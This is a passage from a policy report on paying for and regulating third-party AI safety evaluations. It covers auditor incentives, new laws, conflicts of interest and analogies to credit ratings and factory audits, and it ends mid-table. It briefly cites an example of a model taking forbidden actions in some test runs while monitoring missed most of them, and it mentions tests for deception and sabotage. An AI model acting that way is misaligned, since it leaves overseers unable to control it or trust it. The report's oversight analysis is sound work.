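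In November, Northlight updates its output filter and the attestation lapses. If Marlow could then cancel the contract immediately, Fennel would have a strong reason to keep quiet about the update. A better clause would stop the agent from making payments but let it keep answering questions, and would give Fennel 30 days to repeat the test. Marlow could leave without penalty if the agent failed the test or Fennel missed the deadline.

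### What real buyers have asked for

Real deals like this one are much harder to find. An article on Mondaq, which publishes commentary by professional firms, advises companies that evidence of good AI governance supports procurement and saves time in negotiations with customers, but it doesn't name a buyer that demanded such evidence. In September 2026, CIO Dive, which covers corporate technology, described independent AI testing as something businesses may seek out.

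None of the published accounts of frontier evaluations described so far mentions a customer, cloud provider, investor or joint-venture partner that made the evaluation a condition of a deal. The developer and the evaluator arranged the work between themselves. Such conditions may exist, since they would normally be in confidential contracts, but these accounts include no example that could show whether they improve safety.

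New York City has required a narrower kind of AI audit since 2023. Employers there may not use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer has to comply, so it has a good reason to ask the tool's maker for an audit before buying.

Buyers also request SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers a company's AI policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for improvement. A company whose chatbot often gives wrong answers can still meet the standard if it has a sensible system for finding and dealing with them. The certificate does not give the product's failure rate, but it is useful to a buyer because a company without such a system will probably handle the next fault badly.

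### How SOC 2 became routine

SOC 2 grew out of a narrower auditing standard, SAS 70, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants introduced in 1992. If a company paid an outside firm to run its payroll, the company's financial auditor needed to know whether the payroll firm's controls were reliable. Under SAS 70, one auditor could examine the payroll firm and write a report for all its clients.

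As businesses moved their data to outside software companies, buyers began asking for SAS 70 reports as proof of security. The standard was poorly suited to this because it concerned controls that affect a client's financial accounts. Some suppliers advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", although no such certification existed. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants responded around 2011 with a set of separate reports, including SOC 2.

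SOC 2 appealed to both suppliers and buyers. A supplier with 300 customers cannot host an audit for each one, but it can send them all the same report. A purchasing manager who asks for a standard report can defend the choice of supplier if something later goes wrong. Once enough large buyers asked for SOC 2, small suppliers needed it just to be considered.

Software companies then began selling tools that collect much of the evidence automatically and supply templates for the written policies. These tools can make an audit better and cheaper, since a program can check every employee's laptop daily, while an auditor might look at a small sample. They also make it easier to produce paperwork for controls that hardly anyone follows. The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, and it has no reason to pay for a more careful one if the buyer records only that a SOC 2 report exists.

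Buyers can detect some weak SOC 2 reports by checking the report's type. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. If a supplier had no controls in January and a SOC 2 report in February, the report is either a Type 1 or covers a very short period. Buyers also need to read the exceptions, where the auditor lists controls that failed.

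AI safety attestations would face the same commercial pressure with fewer safeguards against it. SOC 2 auditors are licensed accountants who work to common criteria, while evaluators of AI models have no licence or agreed criteria. Brundage and colleagues list the risk of frontier auditing becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the field's most urgent challenges.

### What the law requires

Governments can create demand for evaluations even if customers do not. The table compares the main measures, including a bill that Congress has not passed.

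| Measure | Who is evaluated | By whom | From when | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, for models with systemic risk | Qualified independent evaluators, with exceptions | AI Act duties began in August 2025 | Helps a developer show that it complies with the AI Act, which carries fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An independent third party with expertise in frontier safety | 1 January 2028 | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
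| California SB 813 | Nobody is obliged to be | Organisations designated by the state | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | An audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit |
| California AB 1405 | Companies having their compliance with state law audited | Registered auditors only | 1 January 2029 | The auditor can lose its registration |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | An external auditor or evaluator | September 2026 | None in law |
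| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "Very large" frontier developers | Federally licensed organisations | Not in force | Not in force |

Only Illinois has passed a law that makes frontier developers hire an outside auditor. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it goes further than the transparency laws in California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

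The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. An auditor checks each year whether the developer has substantially complied with these and related duties, but the audit does not test the model. The developer must also state in its report on each new model how far outside evaluators were involved, though it can lawfully report that none were. This may explain why NPR wrote, months after the signing, that no law mandates third-party evaluations.

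The Illinois law allows the developer to pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the results, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law does not limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer.

The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site without taking copies. The report must describe any material deviations, the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Such a report is closer to a full attestation than most of what evaluators now publish. The developer must publish the report with redactions within 30 days and explain the redactions as far as it safely can. On a plain reading, even the state's attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version.

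The penalties are small for companies of this size. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs at least that much, so a developer that cared only about money might pay the first fine instead. Bad publicity would probably deter developers more than the fine.

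### California's verifiers and auditors

California has started by regulating third-party evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI supported both, according to CNBC.

SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". No company has to hire one under the final text, which is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Designated organisations may charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates", on terms that do not depend on the results. The agency must also develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or remove organisations, for example for misrepresenting their work or having conflicts of interest.

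The law gives developers a practical reason to seek an audit, because they could use a good one in their defence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. An audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so the plaintiff could still argue that it was shallow or covered a different risk.

*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) regulates anyone who sells audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From 2029, these auditors must register, and must state in their reports what they did not assess and where they lacked evidence or access. They may not audit their own work or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. A test of a model's hacking ability for a system card would probably fall outside the law, unless it was used to check compliance with a state requirement. The auditor gives its report to the company,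 which does not have to publish it.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and files information about its services, qualifications and procedures, but does not have to pass an examination. The agency must state that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may still mistake a registration number in an advertisement for one. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft partly for this reason. According to Citizen Portal, it warned that a registry without clear standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The final law requires audits to follow widely recognised industry standards, but only where appropriate ones exist.

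The dates in the laws suggest that most of 2027 will go into preparation, although Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia, for example, has told officials to study whether a system of verification organisations would be feasible, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

### The European code, the White House accord and public procurement

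For companies in general, the EU's rules recommend outside evaluators but don't require them, as NPR reports. A developer can make a firmer commitment by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the independent tests if a model is similar in safety to one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early enough and can't find a qualified evaluator. Because there are only a few dozen evaluators worldwide, the second exception could matter a good deal.

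The White House accord is looser. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page document pledging, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. CNBC reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not specify who pays, how much access the evaluator gets or who receives the findings. A company could apparently satisfy it with a brief review by a firm of its choice. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, which the two companies announced earlier in September, would presumably count too.

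Governments are also large customers, and can demand evidence as a condition of sale without passing a law that covers every developer. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments require frontier audits in public procurement, with the strongest requirements for systems used in areas such as health and defence. They also propose that government contracts require explicit insurance for AI risks. FedRAMP, the American programme for approving cloud services for federal use, is a precedent. Suppliers have traditionally hired accredited outside assessors for it, though like SOC 2 it mainly covers security controls.

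### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded no action on the bill by early September except its referral to two committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

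That left little time to pass the bill before the current Congress ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in November, but that it is unclear what they will do about AI and that states may move faster. Trahan will be in the majority, which should help a new version. Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support third-party auditing.

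The bill would require a harder judgment than the Illinois law does. According to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, licensed organisations would assess whether a developer's framework, if properly followed, is adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. If a framework commits the developer to testing for biological dangers once a year, an Illinois auditor would check whether the developer ran the test. A federal verifier would also have to judge whether once a year is often enough for a company that releases a new model every few months. That judgment would be much more useful, but two competent verifiers could easily disagree about it, and a developer would prefer to hire the more lenient one.

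According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would override state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. Even without such an override, the Illinois law lets developers meet its requirements, including the audit, by complying with a federal law that state officials have recognised as equivalent.

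### Who can afford the condition

These laws mostly spare small companies. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte argues that limiting the federal bill to companies that spend heavily on research lets smaller innovators avoid red tape. But private contracts have no such threshold, and a bank may send a start-up the same questionnaire it sends OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic frontier audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which is about 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 15% to 30% for a supplier that takes in $2 million. A supplier like Fennel would not normally need such an audit, because it did not train the model. But a fixed fee can leave out some of the cost of AI work. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of model credits, which OpenAI provided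 free.

Suppose Marlow pays Fennel $300,000 a year, the full payment test costs $40,000, and Northlight changes Larch 3 or its filters six times a year. If Marlow requires a full test after each change, Fennel spends $240,000 a year, or 80% of what it earns from the contract. If Marlow accepts one full test a year and a $5,000 check after each of the other five changes, Fennel spends $65,000, or about 22%. If ten similar banks accept the same results, the cost falls to $6,500 per bank, or about 2%.

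Small suppliers therefore have the most to gain from a standard attestation that many buyers accept, which was also the attraction of SOC 2. But the ten banks have different payment systems and limits, so the other nine would learn less from a test on a copy of Marlow's systems. The banks could share the expensive part, the attacks on the agent itself, and each pay for a short test of its own connection.

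A shared certificate also makes it easier for buyers to skip the evaluation report behind it. Suppose Fennel's evaluator reports two successful attacks, both since fixed, while a competitor has a clean certificate from an evaluator that tried 50 easy attacks. Zero successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 6%. If Marlow only checks that each supplier has a certificate, both pass, and a manager who glances at the summaries might choose the competitor. Marlow can avoid this by writing its own criterion into the contract, asking for the number of attempts and the list of failures, and asking each evaluator how many of its clients have failed.

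## What happens to findings when the evaluated company pays

Fennel's competitor got its clean certificate without anyone having to lie, by choosing an evaluator with an easy test. A developer can influence what outsiders read in several other ways, most of which also require no false statements in the report.

### How a developer can influence a report

The developer can first influence the findings when it chooses the evaluator. Larch 3 met Calder's criterion, for example, but would have failed under a rule that also capped the success rate of each attack method at 5%. Two honest evaluators could reasonably disagree about that rule, and Northlight could pass by hiring the one that doesn't use it. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. In *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) used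 a theoretical model of credit ratings to show that such shopping can inflate published ratings even if every agency is unbiased.

A developer can also narrow the scope of an evaluation. If the contract leaves out the model's own conduct, the report will contain no bad findings about conduct to remove. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators.

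Softening the language takes more cooperation from the evaluator. In the earlier example, a model took forbidden actions in 12 of 200 runs, and the developer's monitoring missed 9 of them. An evaluator could write that "the model took forbidden actions in 6% of runs, and monitoring missed three quarters of them", or that "in a small share of runs, the model went beyond its instructions, and monitoring caught some of these cases". Both are accurate, but a busy insurer would probably ask questions only after reading the first.

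If the contract allows it, the developer can withhold the report altogether. This power is more useful to a developer that commissions several evaluations, because it can publish a clean report and withhold the others. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that any one evaluator has a 70% chance of finding. With one evaluation, the developer gets a clean report 30% of the time. With three confidential evaluations, it gets at least one clean report about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>), if the evaluators' chances are independent.

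Anthropic now gives some outside evaluators more freedom to publish than others. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers, which the company was still developing in October 2026. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can dispute publicly. The top tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only evaluator in it. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or its own practices. This is a change from March, when METR disclosed that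 Anthropic had a general right to veto publication.

Finally, the developer may buy something else from the evaluator, or sell it something. Even if the evaluation fee is small and fixed, a much larger deal could then depend on good relations between the two companies.

### Pressure without a fee

An evaluator that takes no money from AI companies still needs them to give it access to models for its next evaluation. According to NPR, METR disclosed in a report that its work with unreleased models and its free computing power incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

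Anthropic's tiers could create this kind of pressure. SecureBio, which is in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. SecureBio therefore has something to gain from a smooth review, although nothing suggests that this has affected its work. Anthropic also has a reasonable motive for the trial period. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, it wants to check that new evaluators can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. Evaluators would feel less pressure if Anthropic published the conditions for moving up a tier and ensured that a harsh report could not count against them.

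Personal ties can also make people reluctant to criticise. METR disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against possible bias. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

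Such ties would be hard to avoid completely. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. An evaluator could keep someone off a project if they have a close friend at the developer, but a rule against any past connection would exclude many of the few hundred people who can do the work.

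### A simple model of the evaluator's choice

Suppose an evaluator has found something bad and is deciding how plainly to report it. Let *s* be the chance that the developer hires it again after a softened report, and *h* the chance after an honest one. *V* is the value of the future work, *q* is the chance that someone exposes the softening, and *D* is what exposure would cost the evaluator. Softening the report pays if

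(*s* − *h*)*V* > *qD*.

The left side is the future income the evaluator can expect to keep by softening the report, and the right side is the expected loss from being exposed.

Suppose the developer would renew 90% of the time after a softened report and 50% of the time after an honest one, and that the future work is worth $3 million to the evaluator. Softening the report then earns the evaluator an extra (0.9 − 0.5) × $3 million = $1.2 million on average. If exposure would cost the evaluator $10 million, softening is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below 12%. The expected cost is $0.5 million at a 5% chance of exposure and $1.5 million at 15%.

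| Situation | Expected gain from softening | Expected cost | Better for the evaluator's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of exposure | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | Softening |
| 15% chance of exposure | $1.2 million | $1.5 million | Honesty |
| 15% chance, but a new firm with only $2 million to lose | $1.2 million | $0.3 million | Softening |
| 5% chance, but an 80% chance of renewal after an honest report | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | Honesty |

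These numbers are invented, but they help explain why the same contract may be safe with one evaluator and risky with another. A start-up has less reputation to lose than a well-known evaluator and may need the next contract to pay its staff. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

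The model also applies to unpaid evaluators, though *V* is harder to estimate. Credits that cover only tests of the developer's own model are worth nothing to an evaluator that has stopped testing it. But METR also uses its free tokens for research, and early access gives an evaluator influence and attracts staff and donors.

An evaluator that softens its findings is probably more likely to be caught if it changes a number than if it uses vaguer words. Someone who repeated the test might notice a changed number, but writing "a small share" instead of "6%" would not make the report false. The report may also be hard to check, because the raw results may be confidential and the developer may replace the model within months. Even a serious accident would not prove that a report of "low risk" was dishonest, since accidents can happen when the risk is low.

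The model treats bias as a deliberate decision, but people can also come to believe what suits them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked participants to estimate the value of something while connected to someone with a stake in the answer. The participants' estimates moved towards that person's interests even when they were rewarded for accuracy, which suggests that they believed their own biased estimates. An evaluator biased in this way would not respond much to a higher risk of exposure, because it wouldn't think it had anything to hide.

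### Bond ratings before and after a change of payer

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors used to pay for the ratings of American corporate bonds. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, but Standard & Poor's (S&P) did not until 1974. For almost four years, the same bond could therefore have a Moody's rating paid for by its issuer and an S&P rating paid for by investors.

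*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of nearly 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's.

This is fairly good evidence that payment mattered, because a change in the economy should have affected both agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P might have changed something else in 1974, but its ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or came from weaker borrowers, where it had more reason to please the issuer. The higher ratings were not necessarily less accurate, however, since S&P may have been too harsh before.

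More competition among evaluators may not help if the evaluated company chooses its evaluator. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults. AI developers currently have few evaluators to choose from. More evaluators would ease the shortage of staff, but would also make it easier for developers to find a lenient one.

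### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing brands and other large buyers commission audits of their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid overtime and unsafe conditions. Either the buyer or the factory may pay for the audit. *Monitoring global supply chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits, all by one auditing company, and found that auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

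The study compared existing audits, so factories that paid may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. For example, better-run factories might have been more willing to pay. The next section describes an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat that avoids this problem by assigning audit arrangements at random.

Short and colleagues also found that audit teams reported fewer violations when an auditor had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. The effect of repeat visits suggests that embedded evaluators, who work alongside the same people for months, may also report fewer problems. But they learn where to look during those months, so a developer probably shouldn't replace the whole team each time. Bringing in one or two new people for each project would keep most of that knowledge.

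### Enron's two sets of fees

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in related partnerships. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, and one wrote afterwards that Andersen's fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off its work for the company.

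The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so a rule like FAR.AI's, which limits income from developers to 10% of revenue, would not have flagged it. But Enron was the largest client of Andersen's Houston office and very important to the career of the partner in charge. The people who gained most from keeping the client were a small part of the firm, while the damage reached all of its roughly 85,000 employees. Andersen gave up auditing listed companies in 2002. AIUC's insurance arrangement seems to divide gains and losses in a similar way.

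Enron is a single case, so we can't infer from it how often consulting fees corrupt an audit. Even without the $27 million in consulting fees, the audit fee would have given Andersen a strong reason to keep its client happy. Congress still considered it dangerous for auditors to earn both kinds of fees from the same client, and in 2002 it barred them from selling many consulting services to the listed companies they audit.

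### Evidence that reputation and lawsuits restrain bias

Several studies of the same industries found less bias than the incentives would suggest. *Does size matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) found that local offices of the five largest audit firms were more conservative with the clients that contributed most to their income. A large client's collapse brings more publicity and bigger lawsuits, so an auditor has more to fear from missing a problem there.

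*Do non-audit service fees impair auditor independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied more than 1,000 American companies in financial trouble and found no sign that auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to warn that a company might not survive. *Testing conflicts of interest at bond rating agencies with market anticipation* (Covitz and Harrison, 2003) reached a similar conclusion about bond ratings between 1997 and 2002, inferring from the timing of price changes that the agencies cared mainly about their reputations.

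A few years later, the same agencies' top ratings for complicated mortgage investments proved badly wrong. Reputation may protect investors better in a familiar market, where they can compare decades of ratings with actual defaults, than in a market for new products that few people understand. Frontier AI is more like the mortgage investments in this respect.

Auditors also face pressures that AI evaluators largely do not. An audit firm has many clients, and if a company fails soon after a clean report, its shareholders can sue the auditor. An AI evaluator may have only four or five possible customers and, as explained earlier, might have no legal duty to outsiders who rely on its report. In the model's terms, *q* and *D* are probably lower for most AI evaluators than for a large audit firm. A few evaluators with a strong public reputation, such as METR, may be exceptions.

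### The missing measurement for frontier AI

Nobody seems to have measured whether payment changes the findings of frontier AI safety evaluations. Evidence from bond ratings and factory audits makes an effect plausible, but its size could be quite different in AI, or close to zero for the most careful evaluators.

Paid and unpaid evaluators also differ in what they test, so simply comparing their reports would not show whether payment changes the findings. A fair study would have both groups look for the same risk in the same version of a model. It would also need the reports that developers blocked from publication.

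There are also too few evaluations to show whether payment affects findings. Suppose unpaid evaluators report a serious problem 30% of the time and paid ones 20% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need nearly 300 evaluations of each kind to detect that difference reliably. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted only about 166 evaluations run by outsiders. For now, a relying party has to use the terms of each arrangement to judge whether the evaluator is independent.

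### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September 2026. According to the company's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years.

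Anthropic and Accenture already had a large business relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude and training for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

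In response to objections to its direct funding of evaluators, Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for paying independent evaluators but argued that the work was too urgent to wait. In the long term, it wrote, "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It also wanted non-profits to try parts of embedded evaluation with their own money. METR's team began working inside the company about a month later.

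The companies have said much less about their other business. Anthropic did not respond when NPR asked for comment, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not address the possible conflict. Accenture stressed Faculty's experience of testing models for leading developers and its work in government, defence and healthcare. Anthropic argued that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI would help it evaluate models. These are good reasons to think Faculty can do the work, but they don't show that it would be free to publish unfavourable findings. Accenture does not meet the September letter's condition on other commercial business.

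Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Clubic points out the tension between ruling out financial dependence and Anthropic's paying Accenture directly.

Accenture as a whole probably does not depend on Anthropic, because its annual revenue is about $70 billion. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture in five equal yearly payments, which neither company has said will happen, each payment would be $200 million, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue. But Enron was also a small share of Andersen's revenue. The contract could matter a great deal to Faculty, which Accenture bought only this year, and to the executives who run the Claude practice.

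The business group creates a conflict of interest that would remain even if a pooled fund or a government paid Faculty's fee. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous to use in business, Accenture's own consultants would have a harder time selling it.

Other incentives favor honest reporting. Accenture could sell clients a competing model, because it announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Those clients would be angry if Accenture installed a system it knew was faulty. And Anthropic would risk losing an important customer if it punished Accenture for an honest report. Still, two companies that gain from a partnership both have reasons to settle disagreements quietly.

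Faculty's access and publication rights were still more limited than METR's in October. Faculty's first published reports will be better evidence than the announcements, especially if they include findings that make Claude harder to sell. Accenture could reassure readers sooner by disclosing what the business group earns from Claude. It could also keep the people who sell Claude from reviewing Faculty's work or setting its staff's pay.

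### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. It measures capability rather than safety, and developers like to advertise high scores on it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%.

Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper around the same day, but the funding became widely known only in January 2025. A contractor then wrote online that many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about it. Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had access to the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back to check for misuse. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said the contract had barred it from disclosing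 the partnership until around the launch of o3. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the o3 score was legitimate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap does not prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public version was different from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and Epoch's set of problems had changed.

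Nobody has shown that the funding changed a score. The damage came mainly from the secrecy, because readers in December could not consider OpenAI's role when judging its result. Some mathematicians had also contributed work to the project without knowing who would own it. A sentence disclosing the funding in the original announcement would have prevented most of this damage, but Epoch had signed a contract that prohibited it. An evaluator can agree to keep a model's design confidential without agreeing to hide who is paying.

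### Whether evaluators lend developers undeserved credibility

Some people who worry about extinction from AI think that outside evaluations do harm even if every report is accurate. They argue that a developer gains credibility by naming a respected evaluator and gives up little, since it can usually release the model whatever the evaluator finds. Politicians may hear that independent experts are checking the models and conclude that they don't need to act. They may also take an evaluator's silence about extinction as reassurance.

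These critics also object to who bears the burden of proof under evaluation. Developers can normally proceed unless somebody shows that a model is dangerous. The critics would require developers to show that their work is safe before continuing, much as American drug makers must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Evaluators admit that their tests cannot provide this proof of safety.

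Supporters reply that lawmakers can require tests more easily if competent testers already exist. Drug regulation also developed in stages, and the United States did not require proof of effectiveness until 1962, after a public scandal. Supporters add that evaluations have led to changes without any legal order. Developers fixed problems that the British and American government institutes found, and Anthropic revised its sabotage report after METR questioned it. They defend the movement of staff between evaluators and developers by noting that financial regulators also hire people from the banks they supervise, because few others understand the business.

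Risk reports also partly address the objection about the burden of proof, because the developer has to make the case for safety. But a poor argument has few consequences. When METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report on automated research inadequate, no rule required Anthropic to restrict Opus 4.6 until it had better evidence.

The amount of undeserved credibility an evaluation creates probably depends on what the public gets to read. A system card that only names METR and calls its results "consistent with" the company's view lets the developer benefit from much of METR's reputation while disclosing few of its doubts. METR's own reviews are harder to use as advertising because they list the disagreements and the claims METR could not check. But even a full report cannot stop a developer from going ahead, and the fines under the Illinois law are probably too small to deter one.

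## Other ways to choose and pay evaluators

Researchers have tested a different way of choosing and paying auditors at factories in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a private firm they hire. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers and the state's pollution regulator replaced that arrangement for about half the plants in two industrial regions.

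### The Gujarat experiment

Under the old system, plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

Of the 473 plants in the sample, 240 kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid it a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

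Under the old system, auditors falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit 29% of the time. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance less often under the new one, so the improvement wasn't only due to more honest firms volunteering.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a standard deviation was nearly seven times the legal limit, so a fifth of one is a large change. Part of the estimated drop is due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of those plants.

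Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's penalties. It rarely threatened to close plants slightly over the limit, but it issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded it more than tenfold. Better reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where plants expected the regulator to act on them.

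The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. The changes also depend on each other. Even with a central pool, plants that could still choose their auditors could pick lenient ones. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and work no differently. Reported pollution jumped as soon as accuracy pay began, which is the best evidence on a single change. It is weaker than a randomised comparison, though, because something else might have changed at the same time.

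Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat, where a second technician could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. Two evaluators who ask whether a model would deceive its developer may use different tests and reach different answers, even if both are careful. Paying them to agree could push both towards the most conventional test. Paying for accuracy makes more sense for narrow tasks, such as grading answers to a fixed set of questions.

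The effect may not be the same size for AI evaluations either. Many Gujarat auditors charged less than the cost of taking the measurements, while the main concerns in AI are narrow scopes, soft wording and missing reports. The experiment is good evidence that auditors respond to how they are chosen, paid and checked, but it doesn't show how much similar changes would improve AI evaluations.

### Who else could pay

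Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the evaluated company pay, but do not recommend one because there is little evidence on how well they work. The main options differ in who chooses the evaluator and who pays.

| Source | Path of the money | Who chooses the evaluator |
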